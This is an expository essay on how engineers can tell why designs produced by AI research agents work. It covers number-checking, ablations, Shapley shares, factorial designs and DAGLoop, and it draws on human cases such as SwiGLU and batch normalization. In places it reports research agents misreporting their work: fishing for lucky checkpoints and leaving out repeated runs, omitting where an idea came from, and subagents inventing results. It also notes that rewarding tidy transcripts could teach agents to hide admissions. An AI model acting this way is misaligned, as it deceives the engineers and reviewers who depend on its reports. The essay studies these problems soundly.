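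Misplaced numbers are especially harmful in a design rationale because a causal contribution is calculated as the difference between two scores. If one score comes from another run, the difference can show a contribution that doesn't exist or hide one that does. Searching the files for the number is a poor check, since it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number with the labels on each matching value in the files. Its score is

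*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| · √|*C*|),

where *C* is the set of words around the number in the paper and *E* is the set of words in the label. With eight words in *C*, six in *E* and three in common, *s* = 3 / (√11 · √8) ≈ 0.32, well above the threshold of 0.12. The checker then repeats the calculation for ten nearby false values and certifies the number only if the true value scores higher than all of them. It certified 85 of the 211 results, and 78 of these were correct. Many of the numbers it did not certify were also correct, so a failure to certify is a reason to look more closely and nothing more.

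The checker certified an average of 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers, though it could process only four of those papers. For seven of the other eight agents, the average was between 8% and 17%. GPT-6 Astra also left SDPO out of its InnovationEval write-up, so an agent can evidently report numbers that mostly pass the check and still omit where its idea came from.

The pass rates depend on the judge. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave 30 of the submissions to a second language model, which passed 12, while the official judge had passed 6. Reviewers who see only the paper have less evidence to judge by. Kirgis and colleagues found that one automated tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts that other reviewers considered weak. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that this tool cannot be trusted on its own.

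### Right result, wrong explanation

Even when every number in a paper is correct, the explanation can be false. Eulig tested this with a physics simulation in which the right explanation was known. The agents had to find a way to distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons, by the arrival times of the light they produce in a block of ice. A muon travels in a straight line, and part of its light reaches the detector in a sharp early burst. An electron sets off a compact shower of particles, whose light arrives over about 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second).

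A good measure of the early burst of light is the share of photons that arrive within one nanosecond of the first. At a distance of 10 metres, this share was 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons. Three of the five agents that worked without hints instead computed the share that arrived in the first 20% to 25% of each event's own time range, which was 0.69 for muons and 0.92 for electrons. The agents explained that electrons produce a sharper early burst, but muons do.

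The real cause was that electron events contain many more photons. A few late photons stretch the time range, so most of the others fall into its first quarter. The effect should fade with distance as the number of photons falls, and at 25 metres both particles scored 0.51. An agent that understood the mechanism could have predicted that the measure would work at close range but stop working farther away. The three agents' explanation gave no basis for predicting that limit.

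Across all the conditions, Eulig found such cases in 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and in 3 of 8 runs with two other models. The samples are small, and the counts depend on Eulig's rule for when an explanation contradicts the data. But the errors could be checked against the agents' own results, which makes them more serious than a wrong guess about something nobody had measured.

In another condition, Eulig planted a false claim in the instructions, that electrons have the larger early share. All five agents computed the share and reported the opposite. One of them then chose a different measure, the spread of the arrival times, and defended it by saying that the muon's path alone spreads the light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave a spread of 6.73. This agent had used the data to correct the planted claim but did not check its own explanation against the same data.

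Two other agents described the muon's light correctly, including the late photons that electrons lack. That explanation implies using a very narrow time window, but neither agent chose one, which suggests that the explanation, though true, did not determine their choice of window. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Lanham and colleagues (2023) for the general point that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect the process that produced its answer, even when the model has no incentive to deceive.

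### Agents that reported honestly

Kirgis and colleagues found much better reporting in a study of open-ended research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and $3,000 to spend on the language model. One question was about controlling a language model's personality, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tables was built to handle. The researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' results and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

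The agents' reports, however, largely matched their work. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents started with ambitious claims but dropped them when the results were negative, and they supplied code to reproduce every result. In five cases a subagent, a helper assigned a task by the main agent, invented or misrepresented a result. The main agent had instructions to check its helpers' work and caught all five.

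The researchers also repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, which registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding. In Epoch's InnovationEval, the same model had not mentioned its repeated runs. The goal may explain the difference, since the agents in InnovationEval had a baseline to beat, while an agent writing a paper could report that an idea had failed. If that is right, engineers should be most suspicious of write-ups from agents working to raise a score, which is now the most common kind of loop.

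The study also shows that a plan is good evidence of which alternatives an agent knew about, but not of whether it compared them. In the personality project, the agent planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours. It tried the first, got some basic positive results and stopped exploring after five hours without testing the other two. Someone who read the plan but not the transcript would think that the chosen method had beaten the others. Such departures from the plan are common. In *Into the Unknown*, agents failed 27% of the checks on whether they had kept to their stated method.

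In the project on tables, the agent recorded its results accurately but drew the wrong conclusion from them. It tested a handful of signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap". The record included nearly the same objection from the agent's own automated review, which had said that six hand-designed statistics could not establish such a claim.

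### Evidence of a selection reason

A loop like Karpathy's keeps or discards each change based on its score, so the agent's written explanations can only explain why it proposed the change. When the agent itself decides what to keep, its transcript is the main evidence of its reasons.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes a run whose transcript gives good evidence of why the agent made a design choice. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had ten hours to train a small language model to write Python. It began with 203,178 examples, but the training timed out after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With just under four hours left, the agent wrote that it would cut the data to 20,000 examples and enlarge the batches. Its final run used 30,000. An engineer who had only the final script might suppose that more data had made the model worse. The transcript shows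 that the agent was short of time, so an engineer with a longer deadline should try the full set.

That reason is credible because the agent wrote it down before making the change, and because it matches the clock and the error message, which the agent did not write. If the full transcript and the same model are still available, an engineer can also test the reason in a way that is impossible with a human designer. The engineer can restore the run to the moment before the decision, change the time remaining, and sample the decision many times. If the agent still cuts the data with 40 hours left, the deadline was not the real reason.

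Statements that count against an agent's own claims also deserve extra weight. Fable 5's remark about fishing for checkpoints undermined the result it went on to report, and it is hard to see why Fable 5 would have written it if it were untrue. A transcript without such a remark proves less, because an agent can repeat a run for the same purpose without mentioning it. The command log would still contain the repeated runs, so in that case it is better evidence than the agent's written reasoning. Builders could also make transcripts less candid by rewarding agents for ones that read well, since an agent can easily earn that reward by leaving out such admissions.

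The final paper is the weakest evidence of why an agent chose something. Human researchers also tidy the history of their work when they write papers, so a missing dead end is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. But a reader who has only the paper cannot distinguish harmless tidying from what Fable 5 and Sol did. The paper may also be the only evidence available. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note in their survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) that these systems seldom expose the seeds, traces and intermediate outputs needed to check a result.

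### Why a mechanism needs more than a record

A transcript can establish what the agent was trying to do, because it records the agent's actions. Whether the agent's explanation of a mechanism is correct depends on the system, which behaves the same way whatever the agent wrote. The agents in Eulig's study that misread the early burst were probably sincere, in that their explanation agreed with their choice, but they were still wrong about the light.

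A plan comes closest to evidence for a mechanism, because it can contain a prediction that the next experiment might contradict. But one success may fit several explanations. If the spike in the early loss disappears when the agent adds the gate, the gate may be keeping the first updates small, or it may be weakening one badly scaled layer that caused the spike. If the engineer repairs that layer and removes the gate, the spike should return only if the first explanation is right. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that agents should focus on tests like this, which could prove a claim false, because neither a fluent explanation nor one significant result verifies it.

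Eulig proposes a simple test, which is to try the agent's claim one step outside the conditions in which the agent tested it. This exposed the explanations that the agents had generalized too far. To check the others, Eulig had to recompute a measure already known to be correct, which an engineer with a new design will not have. The written explanation is useful in such a test mainly for deciding which condition to change.

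## How can experiments show why a design works?

The usual first experiment on a finished design is an ablation, but its result depends on what else is in the design. Let *f*(*C*) be the average score of a design that contains the set of choices *C*. The effect of choice *i*, given *C*, is

*f*(*C* with *i*) − *f*(*C*).

Suppose a training recipe has two optional choices and these average scores:

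| Choices in the recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 70 |
| Choice 1 only | 70 |
| Choice 2 only | 68 |
| Both | 75 |

The bare recipe scores 70. Adding only choice 1 leaves the score at 70, adding only choice 2 lowers it to 68, and adding both raises it to 75. Removing choice 1 from the pair therefore lowers the score by 75 − 68 = 7 points, and removing choice 2 lowers it by 75 − 70 = 5. These two removal effects sum to 12 points, although the pair gains only 5 over the bare recipe. The extra 7 points are the interaction, 75 − 70 − 68 + 70, which is how much better the pair does than the effects of adding each choice alone predict. Removing either choice also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

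A loop that tries one change at a time would discard both choices and never find the pair. If a lucky seed made it keep choice 1 and it then tried choice 2, the log would show a real gain of 5 for choice 2 and only a chance gain for choice 1, even though the finished recipe needs both.

The benefits of design choices can also overlap. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation various improvements to language models save. Multiplying the separate savings predicts a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the combined changes gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. When two choices provide the same benefit, removing either one alone may have almost no effect, so an engineer who ran only those two ablations might wrongly remove both.

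### Sharing out the credit

Shapley shares, a method from game theory, divide the total gain among the choices. The calculation adds the choices in every possible order and averages what each one contributes when it arrives. If choice 1 comes first, it contributes 0 and choice 2 then contributes 5. If choice 2 comes first, it contributes −2 and choice 1 then contributes 7. The shares are therefore

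choice 1: (0 + 7)/2 = 3.5

choice 2: (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5,

which sum to the total gain of 5.

*HyperSHAP* (Wever, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) applies Shapley's rule to the settings of a learning program. It starts from a default configuration, switches every possible subset of settings to the tuned values, and divides the improvement among the settings. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares sum to the total, interchangeable choices get equal shares, a choice that never changes the score gets zero, and a choice's share for the sum of two scores is the sum of its shares for each score.

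The shares do not show how the choices interact. Suppose a second recipe scores 70 with neither choice, 73.5 with choice 1, 71.5 with choice 2 and 75 with both. Its shares are also 3.5 and 1.5, but its choices work independently. Removing choice 2 lowers the second recipe's score to 73.5 but the first recipe's to 70. Wever and colleagues therefore also calculate interactions, which are positive when settings help each other and negative when they overlap. These numbers do not explain why the first recipe's choices work better together.

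### The cost of an ablation

Twenty yes-or-no choices have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and exact Shapley shares need a score for every one. Each score is also noisy. To detect a true difference *d* between two designs when seed noise has a standard deviation *σ*, an engineer needs about

*k* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *σ*²/*d*² ≈ 16*σ*²/*d*²

training runs per design. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning a four in five chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.1 points and noise of 0.2, this gives about 64 runs per design. The 32 runs in the earlier replication example would miss such an effect about half the time. At four GPU-hours per run, 128 runs take 21 GPU-days, and they measure one choice in one context.

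A fractional factorial design saves runs by using each one in many comparisons. In a suitably balanced set of 128 runs, each of the 20 choices is on in 64 runs and off in the other 64, so the same runs can estimate all 20 average effects. The saving depends on the assumption that only a few effects are large, which *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) calls effect sparsity. In practice, this usually means assuming that interactions among several choices are negligible.

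Suppose the worked example had a third choice that does nothing, and we ran only four of the eight combinations, with choice 3 on when choices 1 and 2 are both on or both off. The two runs with choice 3 score 75 and 70, an average of 72.5. The two without it score 70 and 68, an average of 69, so the useless choice appears to add 3.5 points. These four runs cannot separate the effect of choice 3 from the interaction between choices 1 and 2. Statisticians call this aliasing, and repeating the same runs with more seeds will not remove it.

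*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) tested five published improvements in a language model with about 51 million active parameters. It used a fractional design, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. This design can distinguish single effects and pairwise interactions from one another, but not from interactions among three or four changes.

One of the five changes is a gate on the output of the attention layers, with other layers made narrower to compensate. Adding it alone to the basic model reduced the loss by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it increased the loss by 0.0018, which is within the margin of error of 0.0043. The other four changes reduced the loss by between 0.019 and 0.098 on average, and their effects were mostly additive. An engineer who tested the gate only on the basic model would have overestimated its benefit. But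 the model with all five changes had the lowest loss in the study, and Sengupta never ran it without the gate, so the average does not justify removing the gate from that model.

*Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) handles a similar gap sensibly. Its main experiment tested 8 of the 16 combinations of four components, and a follow-up run tested a ninth, which the average effects predicted would be best.

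### Functional analysis of variance

Functional analysis of variance, or functional ANOVA, can use runs that already exist. It divides the variation in scores across a space of designs into parts for single choices, pairs and larger groups:

*V* = Σᵢ *V*ᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ *V*ᵢⱼ + …

In the worked example, the four scores average 70.75. Recipes with choice 1 average 72.5 and those without it average 69, each 1.75 from the mean, so *V*₁ = 1.75² ≈ 3.06. For choice 2, the averages are 71.5 and 70, so *V*₂ = 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The total variance is 6.69, which leaves 3.06 for the interaction. The interaction accounts for 46% of the variance, as much as choice 1.

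When a design involves many choices, most combinations have not been tested. *Hyperparameter Importance Across Datasets* (van Rijn and Hutter, 2017) describes the standard solution, which is to fit a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to the existing runs and use it to predict the missing scores. A computer can then calculate the necessary averages from the trees in seconds. *Quantifying Individual and Joint Module Impact in Modular Optimization Frameworks* (2024) applies the same analysis to the interchangeable modules of an algorithm, so the method also works for choices that aren't numerical settings.

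The result is reliable only if the forest predicts untried designs well. This is doubtful when the forest is fitted to an agent's log, because the agent concentrates on changes it expects to work and may leave large parts of the design space almost untested. Its edits can also create settings that exist only when an earlier edit is present. *Conditional PED-ANOVA* (2026) addresses settings of this kind.

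The variance shares also depend on which options the analysis includes. Wever and colleagues show this with two settings that each add one point when set to the right value. If the first setting has two possible values and the second has ten, and all are equally likely, the first accounts for 74% of the variance and the second for 26%, even though both add the same amount. Li's figure of 94% for architecture had a similar weakness. Van Rijn and Hutter also point out that a setting can account for much of the variance even if one default value is best nearly everywhere. A large share means that bad values hurt performance a lot, but it isn't evidence that the agent's value is better than the default.

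### Testing each decision with its prerequisites in place

These methods treat every combination as meaningful, but some choices make no sense without others. A training objective that uses a new representation of the data cannot work if the representation is missing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGLoop*, built a research agent that takes such dependencies into account. It works in five steps:

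1. A language model, the planner, splits a proposed method into design decisions. For each one it writes down the rationale, the effect it expects, the conditions that the effect requires, and an experiment with a criterion for success.
2. The planner states which decisions depend on which. The program turns these statements into a directed acyclic graph, with arrows from prerequisites to the decisions that need them, and rejects any plan whose arrows form a loop. A second agent checks that each experiment tests the stated effect.
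3. For each decision, the system builds a control that contains all its prerequisites and a treatment that adds the decision. It runs both under the same conditions.
4. It keeps the decisions that pass, revises those that fail, and saves each result with the prerequisites that were in place.
5. It assembles the whole method and scores it with the task's official evaluator. Only a complete method can replace the current best.

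In the worked example, choice 1 could be the representation and choice 2 the objective. A score test would reject the representation because it doesn't raise the score on its own. DAGLoop instead runs a property check, which measures whether the representation has the feature the objective needs. If it does, the system tests the objective with the representation in place and finds a gain of 75 − 70 = 5.

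The overall scores of 70 and 75 are not enough to show this. If the representation alone had scored 78, adding the objective would have lowered the score by 3 points, yet the overall scores would have been the same. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that the scores of the baseline and the complete method do not determine whether a given decision helped.

DAGLoop never has to run the design that has the objective but not the representation, which scores 68, so it relies on the planner's statement that the objective needs the representation. If that statement is wrong, a useless component can pass its property check and stay in the design. An engineer who wants to justify the representation should run the objective without it.

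The criterion for a score test can also be weak, since any positive gain may pass by default. In one recorded comparison on an encryption task, unrolling a loop and fetching data early reduced the runtime from 0.0467 to 0.0459 seconds, a gain of about 1.7%. In a graphics task, the system recorded 0.2111 seconds for the first component and then 0.2266 seconds for the control that contained it. If the code was the same, timing noise in the graphics task was about 7%, several times the gain in the encryption task. A stricter test is therefore needed even when the system gives a written rationale.

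Wang and colleagues tested DAGLoop on the 36 tasks of AutoLab, a benchmark whose tasks include speeding up programs and training models. With the language model GLM-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, DAGLoop had a mean score of 0.6459, against 0.5831 for a general-purpose agent called Terminus-2. DAGLoop won 19 tasks, tied 7 and lost 10.

Two tasks account for about three quarters of that lead. DAGLoop scored 1 and Terminus-2 scored 0 on a task about adapting an image model, and they scored 0.7378 and 0.0006 on one about serving a language model. Their mean scores on the other 34 tasks were about 0.633 and 0.617. DAGLoop had only one run per task in this comparison, while Terminus-2 had two. Three further comparisons, with reasoning switched off and two runs per task for both agents, are better evidence. DAGLoop led by 0.09 to 0.12 in all three.

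DAGLoop did much worse than Terminus-2 on choosing training data for instruction-following (0.6177 against 0.8581) and on merging sorted database files (0.1780 against 0.3479). Wang and colleagues do not explain these losses. They also do not report how much compute the agents used, and they switched off the time limits for both, so the extra experiments may have made DAGLoop use considerably more compute than Terminus-2.

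They did run ablations of the system itself, on six tasks with another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and two runs of each version per task.

| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Full DAGLoop | 0.5374 |
| Results shown to the agent as a plain chronological history | 0.5173 |
| Each component tested without its prerequisites | 0.5002 |
| No component tests, only scores for complete methods | 0.4911 |

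The full system came first on all six tasks, though on one its lead was only 0.0013. Component ablations that ignored prerequisites helped the agent little, at least in this small sample. They added 0.0091 to the score, while ablations that respected prerequisites added 0.0463. The experiment measured whether the tests led to better scores, but not how many of the rationales that passed were true.

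### Can language models plan good ablations?

DAGLoop relies on a language model to decide what to test. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) studied that ability separately, using two tasks. In the first, a model reads a machine-learning paper through its method section and proposes five ablations, and the score depends on how many match those in the full paper. In the second, a model reads a complete conference submission and suggests two missing ablations, which are compared with the ones reviewers requested.

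The best model, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average. On the first task, ten PhD students each planned ablations for one paper and reached an F1 score of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for GPT-5.4. The students were also much more selective. A useful ablation might be missing from the published paper, which would make the models look worse than they are, but this seems to be a minor problem. The researchers examined 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched the paper and only 7 of the other 47 were valuable.

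The models were better at suggesting components to remove than at suggesting replacements. Their replacements often just changed a number. This is a serious weakness because a design rationale has to compare a choice with its alternatives.

*AbGen* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made the problem easier by naming the component and asking models only to design the experiment. Human experts rated the best model's designs 4.11 out of 5 and other experts' designs 4.80. The largest gap was in faithfulness, meaning consistency with the paper's own experimental setup, where the model scored 4.00 and the experts 4.93. An automated judge rated their faithfulness almost equally, at 4.85 and 4.84. A second language model that reviews an ablation plan, as in DAGLoop, may therefore overlook the errors that make the experiment uninformative. Newer models may well do better than the ones in these two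 benchmarks.

### From contribution to mechanism

Unlike an ablation, a proposed mechanism has to predict results that nobody has measured yet, such as results at new learning rates, results on other datasets, or measurements taken during training. If the invented gate works by keeping early updates small, updates in the first few hundred steps should be smaller with it than without it. If they are the same size, the explanation is wrong, even if the gain of 0.004 is real.

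van Stein, Kononova and Bäck (2025), in *From Performance to Understanding*, propose building such predictions into automated design. They are concerned with optimization algorithms that language models write. Their loop has four stages: discover new algorithms, explain which components account for performance, describe the problems on which those components help, and generalize the findings into design rules. The rules then guide the next round of discovery.

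The third and most distinctive stage explains why an algorithm works on a particular kind of problem, since no algorithm is best on every possible problem. Researchers can describe a problem by measurable features, such as how many separate peaks it has or whether its variables can be optimized one at a time. They might then propose that a certain way of combining solutions helps on problems with many peaks, and test this rule on a new problem of that kind.

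Van Stein and colleagues propose this as a research agenda and report no experiment with the complete loop. They think current methods cannot fully predict how unseen algorithms will perform on unseen problems. A rule could also predict well without anyone knowing why, as with RegNet's straight-line widths. They therefore want researchers to connect the patterns to known algorithmic mechanisms and test the resulting hypotheses.

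Research on optimizers gives an example of two explanations that make different predictions. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with newer optimizers, including Muon, that treat each layer's weights as a matrix. The newer optimizers trained models with 0.1 billion parameters up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Their benefit may fade as models grow, or it may remain but be masked because the larger models had increasingly unsuitable learning rates and other settings.

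Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested the second explanation. They started from the condition that one training step should change a layer's output by about the same amount however wide the layer is. For Muon, this means that the learning rate should be proportional to

√(*d*ₒᵤₜ/*d*ᵢₙ),

where *d*ᵢₙ and *d*ₒᵤₜ are the numbers of inputs and outputs of the layer. With rules of this kind, and weight decay that shrinks as the model gets wider, Muon and two similar optimizers stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared.

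This is good evidence for the second explanation, because the researchers derived the learning-rate rule from a theory, and changing the rule made the advantage appear and disappear. It doesn't completely settle the disagreement. Wen, Hall and colleagues measured the 1.1 figure with eight times the standard amount of training data for a model of that size, so the amount of data may matter too. Small errors also have large effects in these comparisons. Qiu and colleagues calculate that a 2% change in loss can correspond to a 40% change in estimated computation.

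### Models that can be trained only once

Training the largest models 64 times per design would take too much compute, so engineers have to test most choices on smaller ones. Even a modest change of scale can reverse a ranking. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) reports experiments on how often to repeat a limited set of training text. Repeating the text 36 times gave a lower loss than 24 times at 35 million parameters, but at 80 million, 24 repetitions were better by 0.139, a larger difference than any single change produced on average in Sengupta's study. More seeds at 35 million parameters would have confirmed the result for 36 repetitions, which was the worse choice for the larger model.

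The effect of a design choice can also grow with scale. In the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation as a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. An engineer who ran only the smallest experiments would have underestimated the transformer's advantage. But a group of later improvements to the transformer gave about the same relative saving in computation at every size tested. A single small ablation cannot show whether an effect grows with scale, so the engineer needs results at several sizes. Even then, the trend might change beyond the largest size tested.

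Knowing the mechanism can make a small experiment more informative. *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023) investigates training failures that teams had seen in large models but not in smaller ones trained with the same settings. In one of them, the scores that attention uses to compare words grow too large. The researchers reproduced this failure in small models by raising the learning rate, and found that the remedies that had worked in large models worked in the small ones too. They also predicted two instabilities before either appeared by tracking how the sizes of the network's internal signals and gradients changed with scale.

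The same approach would work for the invented gate. The engineer could measure early updates in models of several sizes, with and without the gate, and record a prediction of how large the updates should be in the large model. The engineer could then check that prediction against the log of the single large run. If the updates were far larger than predicted, the explanation would need revising. Even if they matched, the gate's contribution to the large model's score would still be unknown, because there would be no large model without the gate for comparison.

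## Are human-designed systems better justified?

Human researchers also often fail to meet the high standard of justifying designs with ablations, replications and tested mechanisms. Like agents, they try changes, keep the ones that raise the score and explain them afterwards. If the reasons behind human designs are no better than those behind an agent's, automation may not leave designs much less well justified.

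Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, call the human version of this process "grad student descent". Several students modify a model by trial and error, without a sound hypothesis, and continue in whatever direction brings small gains. When the result is good enough to publish, they think of an explanation for it. This is close to Karpathy's loop, but Gencoglu and colleagues write as insiders and don't count how often it happens. Some well-studied cases are better evidence of how good human designers' reasons are.

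### Gated layers

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process the vector for each word separately. The original feed-forward layer computes

max(0, *xW*₁)*W*₂,

where *x* is the vector and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices of weights. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried replacing it with gated versions of the form

(*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*₂,

where ⊗ multiplies two vectors entry by entry and *f* is a simple function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Each hidden unit now computes two numbers from the input and multiplies them. With ReLU, a unit that computes 2 and −0.5 outputs −1, and a unit whose first number is negative outputs 0.

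The gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer made it a third narrower to keep the number of weights and the amount of computation the same. The table shows the loss on held-out text after full training.

| Function *f* | Ordinary layer | Gated layer |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.677 | 1.645 |
| GELU | 1.679 | 1.633 |
| Swish | 1.683 | 1.636 |
| Sigmoid | – | 1.663 |
| None | – | 1.648 |

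Gating helped with all three activation functions that Shazeer tested both ways. Even the gated layer with no activation function beat every ungated layer, so most of the gain seems to come from the multiplication. Shazeer ran each full training only once, but in shorter runs with several seeds the standard deviation was at most 0.010. These results are good evidence that gating causally contributes to the gain. Shazeer offered no mechanism, writing "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

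The gated layer with Swish, called SwiGLU, then became standard. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted it. The developers of these models knew of a measured benefit but had no explanation for it.

A partial explanation came six years later, from Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*. They study a matrix *K* whose entries measure how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. For a simple two-layer network, they show that gating multiplies each entry by roughly

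*x* · *x*′ / *d*,

where *x* and *x*′ are the two inputs and *d* is their number of dimensions. This factor is about 1 when an example is compared with itself and usually close to 0 for two different examples, so the gate reduces interference between examples.

Suppose each of two examples has an effect of 1 on itself and 0.5 on the other. The eigenvalues of *K* are then 1.5 and 0.5, and their ratio, the condition number *κ*, is 3. If the gate multiplies the effect on the other example by 0.1, the eigenvalues become 1.05 and 0.95, and *κ* falls to about 1.1. In the worst case, each training step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 1/*κ*. This factor is two thirds without the gate and about a tenth with it.

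Gating should therefore speed up training without making the network better at handling new data. Lyu and colleagues found that, at the same training loss, gated and ungated versions of an image model and of GPT-2 had similar gaps between training and test loss. If speed is the only benefit, gating's lead should also shrink with longer training. In Shazeer's experiments, SwiGLU's lead over ReLU in loss fell from 0.053 to 0.041 when training lasted eight times as long. This is only weak support, because most differences in loss shrink as training goes on. The theorem also assumes random inputs and only two layers, so it does not yet explain the gates in a large language model.

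### Batch normalization

The original explanation for why batch normalization works was probably wrong. The method rescales the values in a layer to have a mean of zero and a variance of one across each batch of training examples. Ioffe and Szegedy, who introduced it in 2015, argued that each layer has trouble learning because its inputs keep changing as the earlier layers learn. They called this change internal covariate shift and said that batch normalization helps by reducing it.

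*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation of batch normalization as an example of speculation presented as explanation. Ioffe and Szegedy said the method works by reducing internal covariate shift but never specified how to measure that shift, and later researchers repeated their account as established fact.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018), in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, tested the original explanation that batch normalization helps by stabilizing the inputs to each layer. They trained an image network on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization, with it, and with random noise added after each normalization. The noise had a different mean and variance at every training step, so it restored the instability that batch normalization was supposed to remove. If the original explanation were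 right, the noisy version should have trained badly. It trained almost as well as the version without noise and much better than the network without batch normalization, although its layer inputs were less stable than in either.

Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much a layer's gradient changes when the earlier layers take a training step, in case the harmful shift is something other than a change in mean and variance. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift.

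They propose instead that batch normalization makes the loss change more smoothly as the weights change, which makes larger training steps safe. Early in training, gradients were almost a hundred times more predictable with batch normalization. Other ways of rescaling the values smoothed the loss similarly and worked about as well, even though they made the inputs less stable. These results support the new explanation, but the evidence against the old one is stronger because the noise experiment manipulated the supposed cause. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) offers another explanation, that the method separates the length of a weight vector from its direction.

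Engineers benefited from batch normalization for years while misunderstanding why it worked, like the agents in Eulig's study that found a useful measure but misinterpreted it. The misunderstanding could still have misled anyone trying to improve the method into looking for ways to keep layer inputs stable.

### How many improvements hold up elsewhere?

Gating and batch normalization are successful methods, but many published improvements do much worse when other people test them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) rebuilt more than 40 modifications in one codebase and trained them all with essentially the same settings, in models of about 223 million parameters. Most did not meaningfully improve performance. The ones that did were mainly small changes such as a new activation function, changes that made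 the model larger or slower, or methods originally developed in the same codebase.

Gated layers passed this test, with SwiGLU reducing the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789. The test wasn't fully independent, since Shazeer was one of the researchers. It also included the Evolved Transformer, a design from architecture search, which had a higher loss than the baseline (1.863) but used about 11% less computation. Like many of the human modifications, it brought no clear benefit.

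Fixed settings may have put some methods at a disadvantage. Narang and colleagues checked this for one method, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. Only two improved on the first result, and the best still had a loss of 2.265, against 2.182 for the ordinary transformer.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications in models of 1.2 billion parameters. They measured average accuracy on 12 tasks and used three baseline runs to estimate the noise. Six modifications seemed to help, six seemed to hurt and seven made no detectable difference. After a correction for testing 19 methods at once, only two improvements remained, and one of those, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters with any of three seeds.

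Softpick, the one surviving method, sets small attention weights to exactly zero. Its advantage is less certain than it looks, because a direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gives *p* = 0.0053, which becomes about 0.10 after the same correction. The success rate of one in 19 is only a rough guide, since the 19 methods are not a random sample and Zhao, Lu and colleagues did not tune each one separately.

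### Faster optimizers and slower baselines

The record for optimizers is similar. Wen, Hall and colleagues compared new optimizers with AdamW and found a speed-up of at most 1.4. At that speed-up, AdamW would need 28 billion tokens of text to reach a loss that the new optimizer reaches with 20 billion. They list ten earlier papers on new optimizers, of which eight claimed a speed-up of 2 and one claimed a speed-up of 3.

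Much of the difference came from poorly tuned baselines. Many of the papers used AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3, and Wen, Hall and colleagues made that recipe up to twice as fast for a small model by changing only the learning rate. Giving Lion and AdamW the same settings does not make a comparison fair, because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Even a careful comparison can go wrong. The developers of the Sophia optimizer tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage on models with fewer than 500 million parameters.

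In 2018, Lipton and Steinhardt described how researchers emphasize a new architecture when the gain comes from tuning, or propose several changes at once without an ablation to show which one matters. In one of their examples, Melis and colleagues tuned language models equally and found that the LSTM, hardly changed since 1997, beat a series of newer designs that were supposed to be better. Lipton and Steinhardt chose their examples from researchers they admire and included their own papers, so the pattern isn't limited to weak research. They give no figures for how common it is.

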